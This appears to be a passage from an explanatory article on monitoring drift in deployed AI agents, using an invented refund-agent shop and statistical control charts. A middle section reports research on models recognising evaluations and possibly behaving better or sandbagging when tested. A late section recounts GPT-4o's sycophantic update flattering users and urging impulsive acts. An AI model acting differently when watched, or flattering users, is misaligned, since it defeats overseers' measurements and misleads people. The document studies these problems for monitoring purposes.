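OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it attributes the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. Even so, much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW points out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The rise in the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

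Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its provider designed. The shop has a simpler choice because it wants to predict what its customers will experience. If the live agent keeps its reasoning between messages and the test software discards it, the score is for an agent that no customer deals with. Unlike a change to the test software, a change to the software around the live agent can cause real drift.

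### Leaked and saturated tests

A test can also lose its meaning when the answers leak, even if the scenarios, judge and harness stay the same. A model may meet the test items in its training data, or an engineer may keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passes the scenarios it used to fail. An agent with memory could also learn the test by taking it. If the refund agent stores notes on the 400 scenarios each time, it may do better next month on those scenarios and no better on anything else. The shop should run the suite on a copy of the agent's memory and then delete the copy.

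One way to check for leaks is to compare results on public and private items. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a model's horizon by only 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving them out cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR doubts that a leak caused this and suspects that a few tasks had a large influence. The gap came almost entirely from a handful of tasks about optimising code and models, which Opus 4.6 seems to be good at generally, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's explanation seems reasonable, although outsiders can't verify Anthropic's statement. A gap between public and private items is a reason to look further, but it can't prove a leak by itself.

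The opposite problem is saturation, when the system has become too good for the test. Once a model passes nearly everything, its score can hardly rise, and a flat score may hide continuing change. Kaplan encountered this problem when he had a second judge rate stored replies from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, his reference model got a 7 on 97% of the self-interest replies. He thinks this ceiling accounts for part, but not most, of the drift that reasoning appeared to hide. He advises writing questions on which a model's initial scores are away from both ends of the scale.

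Saturation also makes a score more sensitive to the choice of formula. Opus 4.6 was near the limit of METR's suite, which had few harder tasks left to constrain its curve, so reasonable alternative curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A saturated suite is still useful to an operator who only wants warning of a serious decline, such as the refund agent passing 399 of 400 scenarios every month and then passing 370.

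### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for drift because a model that recognises a test may behave better or deliberately underperform. Suppose the shop adopts a new model version that spots invented customers more easily and is more careful with them. Wrong payments fall in the monthly test, even though the system treats real customers as it did before.

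Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that show a rise from 20% to 80% across training. The Anthropic figures are a lower bound because they count only awareness that the model puts into words, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The two pairs of figures come from different tests, so their levels are not comparable.

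Li and colleagues asked models directly instead of relying on spontaneous remarks. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether the record's purpose was a real task or a measurement. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one can do little better than chance on another. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

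The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest among each company's closed models. This suggests that if an operator keeps the same test suite through several model upgrades, the suite will gradually become easier for the model to recognise.

A model's score for recognising tests can also change when the model has not. Poorly chosen questions can lower the score by up to 0.08, and which model had produced a real-use record explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. Either effect could reorder models whose scores are close. The real-use records also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this during a task or acts on it.

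The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed a model's behaviour on safety questions. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. In Kaplan's own experiments, the unmodified model mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of questions, but on 75% when the prompt was filled with harmful medical exchanges, the set-up that had produced no detectable drift. He identified these mentions using a list of test-related words that he chose after seeing the data. Some evaluators still treat recognition as disqualifying. Kaplan cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment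 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The shop can check for the effect by having staff review a random sample of live refunds each month. If the error rate falls in the test after a model upgrade but not in the live sample, the test results no longer predict how often live refunds go wrong. Two possible explanations are that the model recognises the test and that the test scenarios have leaked.

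### Tracing a change to its cause

The easiest way to guard against a changed judge is to freeze it. The shop should record the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, and keep them the same throughout a series. A frozen judge need not be very accurate. Kaplan argues that its errors cancel when it marks both the earlier and the later version, unless the change is entirely of a kind the judge can't detect. But on a hosted service, the shop has only the provider's promise that the model behind a fixed name will stay the same, and Liu's judge had a dated version name. Running an open model on its own hardware gives the shop more control, but it must then maintain a server and may have to use a weaker judge.

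If the score moves anyway, the shop can have the current judge mark the old outputs again. Write *S*(outputs, judge) for the acceptance rate. The change from July to August then splits into two parts:

*S*(Aug, Aug) − *S*(Jul, Jul) = [*S*(Aug, Aug) − *S*(Jul, Aug)] + [*S*(Jul, Aug) − *S*(Jul, Jul)]

The first bracket compares the agent's outputs under one judge, and the second compares the judges on one set of outputs. Suppose the August judge accepts 87% of the stored July explanations. Then 5 points of the 6-point fall come from the judge and 1 point comes from the agent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Rescoring 400 explanations costs about 62 cents at $0.00156 per judgement, the price Li uses in the study of anchors described below.

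Judges are somewhat random, so a few marks will change anyway. When Kaplan had his classifier label the same 600 replies twice, 98.5% of the labels matched. More seriously, the split assumes that the new judge treats old and new outputs alike. If it has become strict only about long explanations, and the agent has begun to write longer ones, part of the judge's change will be counted as the agent's. If the July judge is still available, having it mark the August outputs would expose this.

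Rescoring shows that the judge has changed, but not whether its old or new marks are closer to those a person would give. To find that out, the shop needs anchors, a fixed set of outputs that people have labelled. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge rescore the anchors throughout live monitoring and tracks the gap between its marks and the human labels. A worse agent cannot change that gap, because the anchor texts stay the same. If the alarm for the anchors sounds before the main alarm for live outputs, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the drift to the judge.

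Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with the judge changing after item 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five live items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on a set of assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each set.

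Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong verdict. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the smaller anchor set was so slow to detect the change that the method attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant replies, although only the judge had changed. Waiting longer before attributing a change to the system helps. In a test where the judge was actually given stricter instructions, extending the wait from 50 items to 300 reduced the wrong verdicts from 29 of 120 to 10.

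The full arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge mark every item, and the anchors account for less than a third of that. People must also label the anchors, and relabel them if the standard changes, as it would if the shop rewrote its refund policy. The method pools all topics, so it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one of them, such as damaged goods. When both the judge and the agent have changed, the method attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline in the agent can go unnoticed until somebody has dealt with the judge.

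Replacing a suite or a harness calls for an overlap run, which tests one unchanged version of the agent under both the old and new setups. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January and had results from both for Claude Opus 4.5. The upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the model's estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the two suites as separate versions, which helps readers avoid accidentally joining their results into one trend line.

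An overlap run roughly doubles the cost of one round of testing. Using the result to convert the whole earlier series is often wrong, because the size of the shift can vary between models and settings. METR's correction affected recent models more than old ones, and the gap between ARC Prize's harnesses ranged from 36 to 80 points for the same model, depending on its reasoning setting. Starting a new baseline is safer. Operators should also do the overlap run before the old suite saturates, which may happen quickly. METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026.

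To guard against leaks, the shop might hold out 100 of its 400 scenarios and let the engineers see only the other 300 when adjusting the agent. If the agent improves on the 300 and not on the 100, the engineers have probably fitted it to the test. The held-out result is less precise, since 100 scenarios give a standard error of 3 points at a 90% pass rate. Once an engineer reads the failures on held-out scenarios, those scenarios no longer count as unseen and need replacing. Drawing replacements from recent customer requests, with personal details removed, would also make the suite harder to recognise as a test, but somebody has to decide the correct outcome of each new case by hand.

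## Finding a trend in a series of evaluations

A series of weekly tests can reveal changes that a comparison of two rounds would miss, because a rise too small to notice from one week to the next may be obvious over two months. But frequent testing also makes it more likely that chance variation will at some point look like drift. Most of the methods for handling this come from factory quality control. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring deployed language models in the same way. The operator summarises the system's behaviour as a score, records how the score varies under normal conditions and applies a fixed rule for raising an alarm.

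Suppose the invented shop now runs 400 scenarios a week with unchanged scoring, and tracks one serious failure, unauthorised refunds. The new baseline failure rate is 2%, an average of 8 failures a week. The shop accepts small variations but wants to know if the rate reaches 4%.

### Four patterns

A series can depart from its baseline in several ways, and a method that detects one well may detect another poorly.

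| Pattern | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | One week has 20 failures because the order database was down during the test | Shewhart chart, followed by a rerun |
| Sudden shift | Failures double after a model update and stay there | CUSUM, with retrospective change-point detection to date the shift |
| Slow trend | Failures creep up as the agent's memory fills with generous decisions | EWMA or CUSUM with a fixed baseline, a logistic slope or the Mann–Kendall test |
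| Cycle | Failures rise whenever the model provider's servers are busy | Comparison with the same point in earlier cycles |

Drift lasts, so a rerun will usually show whether an unusual result is drift or an outlier. Cycles are easier to miss. If the shop always tests early on Sunday morning, it will never see a fault that appears only on weekday afternoons, so it should vary the time of the test. Once it knows about a cycle, it can compare one Monday's results with another's, or run part of the suite at each point in the cycle and combine the results.

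### Shewhart and EWMA charts

Walter Shewhart set out the simplest control chart in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). The operator estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score while the system is working normally, and raises an alarm when a new result falls outside μ ± *k*σ, where *k* is often 3. For the shop, μ is 8 and σ is √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8, so the upper limit is 16.4 and the operator raises an alarm at 17 or more failures. An unchanged agent would reach 17 about once in 300 weeks.

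The chart is good at detecting large jumps and outliers, but it tests each week separately. The agent could fail 15 times every week for a year, nearly twice the baseline rate, without triggering an alarm.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, combines each new result with the earlier ones:

*E*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*E*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is this week's count, *E*₀ is the baseline mean, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the newest result. The average varies less than the weekly counts, so its limits can be tighter. After the first few weeks, the limits settle at μ ± *k*σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.2 and *k* = 3, the shop's upper limit falls from 16.4 to 10.8. A smaller λ makes the chart more sensitive to small, lasting changes and slower to respond to large ones.

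### A CUSUM example

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a particular change. E. S. Page introduced it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The shop first specifies the baseline rate *p*₀ = 0.02 and the rate it wants to catch, *p*₁ = 0.04. If *x* of the *n* scenarios fail in a week, that week's evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better *p*₁ explains the result than *p*₀ does:

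*Z* = *x* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *x*) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

For 400 scenarios, this comes to *Z* = 0.7138*x* − 8.248. A week with 12 or more failures counts as evidence for the higher rate, and a week with 11 or fewer counts against it. The running sum starts at zero and never goes below it:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

The shop raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*, here 5. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good weeks would build up a large negative sum, and a later decline would have to cancel it before the alarm could go off. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same formula within a single answer to find the step where a model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence.

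Suppose the shop records the following seven weeks:

| Week | Failures | *Z* | CUSUM | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2.54 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 9 | −1.82 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 11 | −0.40 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.75 | 3.09 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 15 | 2.46 | 5.55 | 11.7 |

The EWMA passes its limit of 10.8 in week 6 and the CUSUM passes its limit of 5 in week 7, while the Shewhart chart never reaches its limit of 17. An unpaired comparison of week 7 with week 1 gives a *z* of about 1.5, which could easily arise by chance.

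The CUSUM detects the increase that a comparison of two weeks misses because it combines several weeks and treats the baseline as known. Weeks 4 to 7 contain 54 failures, while a 2% rate would produce 32 on average, a gap of 3.9 standard deviations. The two-week comparison uses only two noisy counts, 15 failures and 8.

Real counts would not rise so steadily, since chance alone typically moves each one by about three. The CUSUM does not depend on a steady rise, and would still have reached 5.55 in week 7 if the same counts had arrived in the order 8, 11, 9, 13, 12, 15, 14.

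### False alarms and detection delay

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average time an unchanged system runs before an alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general method for bounding it. For this CUSUM, the average run length is at least *e*ʰ weeks, or about 148 weeks with *h* = 5. A direct calculation for the shop's counts gives a higher figure, roughly 900 weeks, because the sum usually jumps well past the threshold instead of landing on it.

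If the failure rate suddenly doubled to 4%, the CUSUM would take about two weeks on average to detect the change. If the rate rose only to 3%, it would take about eight weeks. A Shewhart chart that raises an alarm at 18 failures has a broadly similar false-alarm rate but would take about three weeks at 4% and 17 weeks at 3%. The CUSUM's advantage is therefore largest for modest changes that persist. Shin and colleagues note that when the rates before and after a change are both known, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

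Raising the threshold by one unit multiplies the guaranteed run length by *e*, about 2.7, but adds only about a third of a week to the delay at a 4% failure rate. The compromise is much harder when the failure rate rises barely above the baseline, because each week then adds little to the sum. Running more scenarios per week would help with both false alarms and delay.

These figures assume that scenarios fail independently while the agent is unchanged. Scenarios can vary in difficulty, but their failures can't have a common cause, such as an order database that times out during ten scenarios in a row. Shin and colleagues prove that the bound can hold without full independence. For the shop, it holds if each scenario has at most a 2% chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier ones. Live conversations are more difficult because, as Xie points out, an agent's earlier responses affect what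 users ask and what the agent does next.

The figures also assume that the true baseline is 2%. If the shop estimated it from a single round of 400 scenarios, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be 2.5%. At that rate, the average time to a false alarm would fall from about 900 weeks to about 43, with no change in the agent. Eight rounds would cut the standard error to 0.25 points and would be worth running before the shop starts the chart.

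An alarm threshold tuned on one model can perform badly on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned its alarm rules for long conversations on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had 18 conversations with deliberate drift and 12 without. One rule, a CUSUM, detected the drift within 33 turns in 6 conversations with Llama and 1 with Gemma. A simpler threshold on a different measure raised an alarm in 11 of Llama's drifting conversations and 16 of Gemma's, but also in 6 and 3 of their stable ones, respectively. In more natural conversations, quality began to fall at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. An operator should therefore set thresholds separately for each system, using data from before any decline.

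The formula for the evidence also has to suit the data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a CUSUM to find where in an answer a model starts making things up. One version took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, far longer than the theoretical minimum, because it wrongly assumed that 33 measurements each followed a bell curve and were unrelated to each other. The shop's count of failures is simpler, and the binomial formula above suits it well.

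### Looking at the results every week

Instead of keeping a running sum, the shop might run a significance test each week and investigate whenever the result was significant at the 5% level. In a year of independent weekly tests of an unchanged agent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%, and the shop could expect between two and three false alarms on average. If every test used the same March baseline, the tests would not be independent, and an unusually good result in March could produce false alarms for months.

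Practical rules often don't account for this problem. Badagi and colleagues recommend running tests daily and flagging any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% over seven days, but they give no false-alarm rate. The shop could interpret this as a fall of more than 5 percentage points from the same day a week earlier. Assuming a 90% pass rate and independent results, chance alone would then trigger the rule on about 1% of days with 400 scenarios and about 17% of days with 40.

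An e-process allows an operator to look at the results as often as it likes and still control the false-alarm rate. It can be understood as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets each week that the failure rate has risen, at odds that would be fair if it had not. On fair odds, no strategy makes money on average. A large profit is therefore evidence that the rate has changed. In symbols, if *W*ₜ is the gambler's money after week *t* and nothing has changed, then

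Pr(*W*ₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This result is called Ville's inequality. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop raises an alarm when the money reaches $20. The 5% covers the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts.

The shop can base the bet on its log-likelihood ratio, multiplying the money by *e* to the power *Z* each week. In the seven-week example, the good results in weeks 1 to 3 reduce the dollar to less than a cent. The next four weeks raise it to only $2.21, well short of $20. The test is valid, but it is slow because it also counts the weeks before the change.

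An e-detector avoids this by starting a new one-dollar bet every week. The CUSUM follows whichever bet has grown the most, and the one started in week 4 is worth about $258 by the end of week 7. Another version, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the values of all the bets. Detection is faster, but the guarantee is weaker, because a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, and the bound of 148 weeks applies only to the average wait for one.

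A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one planned look at the data. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at each look, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The intervals are wider, but the shop can stop testing as soon as one is narrow enough. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues developed general methods for building these sequences in 2021, and Xie recommends this kind of inference for language models in use. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to produce such intervals during an evaluation that selects the most informative questions as it runs. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to auditors who choose each new question after seeing earlier failures and can stop at any time.

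*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies an e-process directly to drift. The test sends each prompt to the old and new versions of a model and scores both replies for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier replies which differences to bet on. The test has a tolerance, ε, so an operator can ignore changes too small to matter. The researchers tried it with zero tolerance on three open chat models, which they fine-tuned to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 replies, the test detected even the mildest alterations of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time, and larger alterations took fewer replies to detect. When the model had not changed, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

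Such a test requires replies from the old version. The shop cannot collect more of them after a silent update, so it would have to store a large set beforehand.

Other researchers use e-processes to monitor a single task. In *E-valuator* (2025), a verifier model scores an agent's progress after each step, and the method calculates whether the scores so far look more like those of failed or successful tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that the operator must estimate both patterns of scores from past tasks. This weakens the exact guarantee to one that holds with high probability, just as an uncertain baseline weakens the shop's bound.

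### Finding the trend afterwards

The methods above are for deciding when to raise an alarm. Once the shop has a series of evaluations, it may also want to know how fast the failure rate is changing and when the change began.

A logistic slope estimates the speed. The shop fits the model

ln(*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)) = *a* + *bt*

where *p*ₜ is the failure rate in week *t* and *b* is the weekly change in the log odds of failure. For the seven invented weeks, *b* is about 0.10, so the odds of failure grow by about 11% a week. Its *z* is about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold. The result is weaker than the CUSUM's because the model estimates the starting level from the same seven weeks instead of taking it as 2%. An advantage of the logistic model is that the shop can add other terms to it, such as one for a weekly cycle or one for a known change in the system prompt.

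The Mann–Kendall test asks only whether later results tend to be higher than earlier ones. It takes every pair of weeks and subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises:

*S* = (pairs in which the later week is higher) − (pairs in which the later week is lower)

This *S* is unrelated to the CUSUM. Seven weeks make 21 pairs, and in the original order all of them rise, so *S* = 21. If the order were random, the chance of a perfect run in either direction would be 2 in 5,040. The less tidy order given earlier has 18 rises and 3 falls, so *S* = 15. A random order would produce a result at least that extreme about 3% of the time.

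The test works even when scores do not follow a standard distribution, as with an LLM judge's ratings from 1 to 7. It also detects curved trends, as long as the scores keep moving in the same direction. But it does not estimate how fast the scores are changing, and a temporary disturbance can show up as a trend if one week's result influences the next. Like any ordinary test, it produces too many false alarms if the shop repeats it every week at the 5% level.

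Retrospective change-point detection looks for the most likely date of a sudden shift. A simple version tries every way of splitting *n* weeks into an earlier part of *k* weeks and a later part, and chooses the split that maximises

*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* × (later mean − earlier mean)²

The first factor prevents the method from favouring a split that isolates one unusual week at the end. For the invented series, the best split is after week 3, with a value of 29.8. Splitting after week 2 gives 28.9 and splitting after week 4 gives 27.4, so the evidence for week 3 over the other two is weak. The CUSUM provides a simpler estimate, the last week in which it was at zero, and this is also week 3.

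Because the method tries many splits and keeps the best, an ordinary significance test on the chosen split would exaggerate the evidence. The method also returns a date even when the change was gradual, as it seems to be here. The shop should treat that date as a reason to check its records from the surrounding weeks, not as proof that something happened then.

### Monitoring many metrics

The shop probably tracks other measures besides unauthorised refunds, which might include wrongful refusals, referrals to staff, response time, cost and customer complaints. Running a separate CUSUM for each of ten measures, all with a threshold of 5, could produce up to ten times as many false alarms as running one.

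The shop can correct for tracking ten metrics by averaging their money totals. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the original guarantee still holds, even if the metrics are related, as referrals and response time probably are. If only one metric has changed, its total must grow ten times as large to trigger the alarm as it would if tracked alone. On the CUSUM's logarithmic scale, this raises the threshold from 5 to 5 + ln 10 = 7.3. For a rise in unauthorised refunds to 4%, the shop would need only about five more days' worth of evidence, though in practice it would have to wait for the next weekly test.

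Another approach looks for unusual combinations. Faster responses and fewer referrals might each be within their normal range, but together they could mean that the agent has begun to pay difficult claims without checking them. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a set of scores is, taking into account how the scores normally vary together:

*D*² = (*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ)

Here *s* is the list of current scores, μ is the list of their normal means, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. *D*² does not distinguish improvement from decline, so someone has to check the individual scores after an alarm. Estimating Σ also takes many rounds of data, so a team that tests weekly will need months to collect enough.

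*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) combines these ideas in Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). AMDM groups about 15 metrics under five headings: capability, robustness, safety, interaction with people and economic impact. It rescales each metric by its recent mean and standard deviation, and compares each group's score with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of that score. It also uses the Mahalanobis distance to look for unusual combinations of the five scores.

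In simulations of agents drifting from their goals, repeated with ten random seeds, AMDM took an average of 5.6 seconds to detect the drift, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. Its false-positive rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed thresholds. The paper also describes 8,400 events logged over two weeks of real use of an office assistant. Two people labelled the anomalies in these events and largely agreed.

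These results are weak evidence that AMDM would help an operator detect drift. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and it gives no separate results for the real logs. Its detection times are for anomalies inserted into simulated data, and they are measured in seconds, whereas the drift that concerns the shop develops over weeks. The numbers are also inconsistent. According to the text, AMDM detected all types of anomaly between 2.3 and 3.9 seconds sooner than fixed thresholds did, but the figures for goal drift show a difference of 6.7 seconds.

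Methods based on a list of metrics are also limited because the operator must decide in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to measure as it runs. Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to choose a feature that seems to have become more common. It bets that the feature will appear in the next text, and settles the bet by comparing that text with a calibration set from before any change. Choosing the feature first prevents the monitor from betting on something it has just observed. In the paper's tests, a calibration set of 30 texts was enough to keep false alarms near or below the intended level.

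In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. One version of the monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, and it learned to use questions about ambience. It was only slightly slower to detect the change than a benchmark method that was given the average difference between the reviews before and after the change.

The team also tested the monitor on clinical notes that an AI scribe had drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than those with a fixed measure. The change was an improvement. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary material, which agreed with what many of them reported.

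This test used an update that the researchers knew about, so it does not show how often the monitor would detect an unannounced one. A monitor of live text can also raise an alarm when the patients or the doctors' editing habits change, so the shop would have to check any alarm by running its fixed suite.

### Rolling baselines

An operator has to choose whether to compare new results with a fixed baseline or with recent results. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous eight weeks, needs less maintenance because it adjusts to ordinary changes, but it can also hide slow drift completely.

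Suppose the refund agent starts with 8 failures a week, and the rate rises by one every four weeks. After 32 weeks the rate has doubled. But it is never more than about one failure above the average of the previous eight weeks, while chance moves the weekly count by about three, so each week looks normal compared with the weeks before it.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a related result for sudden shifts. After a lasting shift, a Shewhart chart with a rolling window of *w* observations can detect the change better than chance only during the next *w* observations. After that, the window contains only shifted data, and the alarm rate returns to the usual false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline also stops gaining evidence once the shifted data fill the window, though it keeps the evidence it had already accumulated.

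Fixed baselines can cause false alarms when behaviour changes for legitimate reasons. Helm and colleagues simulated agents that shared information about questions, some of which had answers that changed over time. A chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned new answers, although nothing was wrong. A chart with a rolling window of 200 observations mostly stayed within its limits. Their proof assumes independent observations, which they acknowledge did not hold in the simulation, but any chart that sets its limits from recent data will eventually treat a lasting change as normal.

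AMDM has this weakness in two places. It rescales every metric by its recent mean, and it compares the newest score with the EWMA, which moves along with the score. A standard chart instead compares the EWMA with a fixed centre line. With λ = 0.25, the gap between the newest score and the EWMA under steady drift never exceeds three times the drift per step, however far the score has moved overall. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that the EWMA responds well to gradual drift.

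Abbas and colleagues calculate *D*, the share of outcomes that changed, by comparing each version only with the one before it, which can hide a gradual trend. If ten updates each change the outcome of a different 1% of requests, *D* is 1% every time, but after the tenth, 10% of outcomes differ from the original. The shop should also calculate *D* between the current version and the one it originally approved.

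The requests in a fixed suite stay the same, so most of the legitimate changes that make a rolling baseline attractive do not arise. The shop can use the fixed baseline for its main CUSUM and keep a rolling chart for live traffic, where seasonal changes would otherwise cause constant alarms. When a new refund policy calls for a new baseline, the shop should also keep the old one, because a series of replacements that each seem reasonable can hide how far the agent's behaviour has drifted.

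## Documented cases and how each was noticed

In several of the best-documented cases of drift, users noticed the problem first, even though the developer was already running many tests and the results looked good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company did not say how many people used this version, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's total at 500 million users a week.

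The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably added to the effect, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

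Most checks before release, including offline evaluations and A/B tests, generally gave good results. The offline evaluations tested the model on stored prompts before any user saw it. In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

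The only doubts came from the expert testers, experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against two sets of favourable figures. It released the update because the test users had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

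The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and the test counted them. It also counted thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to please people in the moment should do well on that test even if its advice is bad. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

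OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release checks, and said it might let volunteers try some updates first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations. OpenAI published these plans within a week of the rollback,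 before anyone could tell whether they worked.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic took longer to find the faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was the routing error described earlier, and two more began before the company found it.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Published extent | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
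| Servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No share given | 2 September |
| Servers sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No share given | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If requests were independent, a user would need about 44 of them to have a 30% chance of meeting the error at a rate of 0.8%, but only two at 16%. In practice, follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The rate also depended on where people bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004%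 on Google's Vertex AI.

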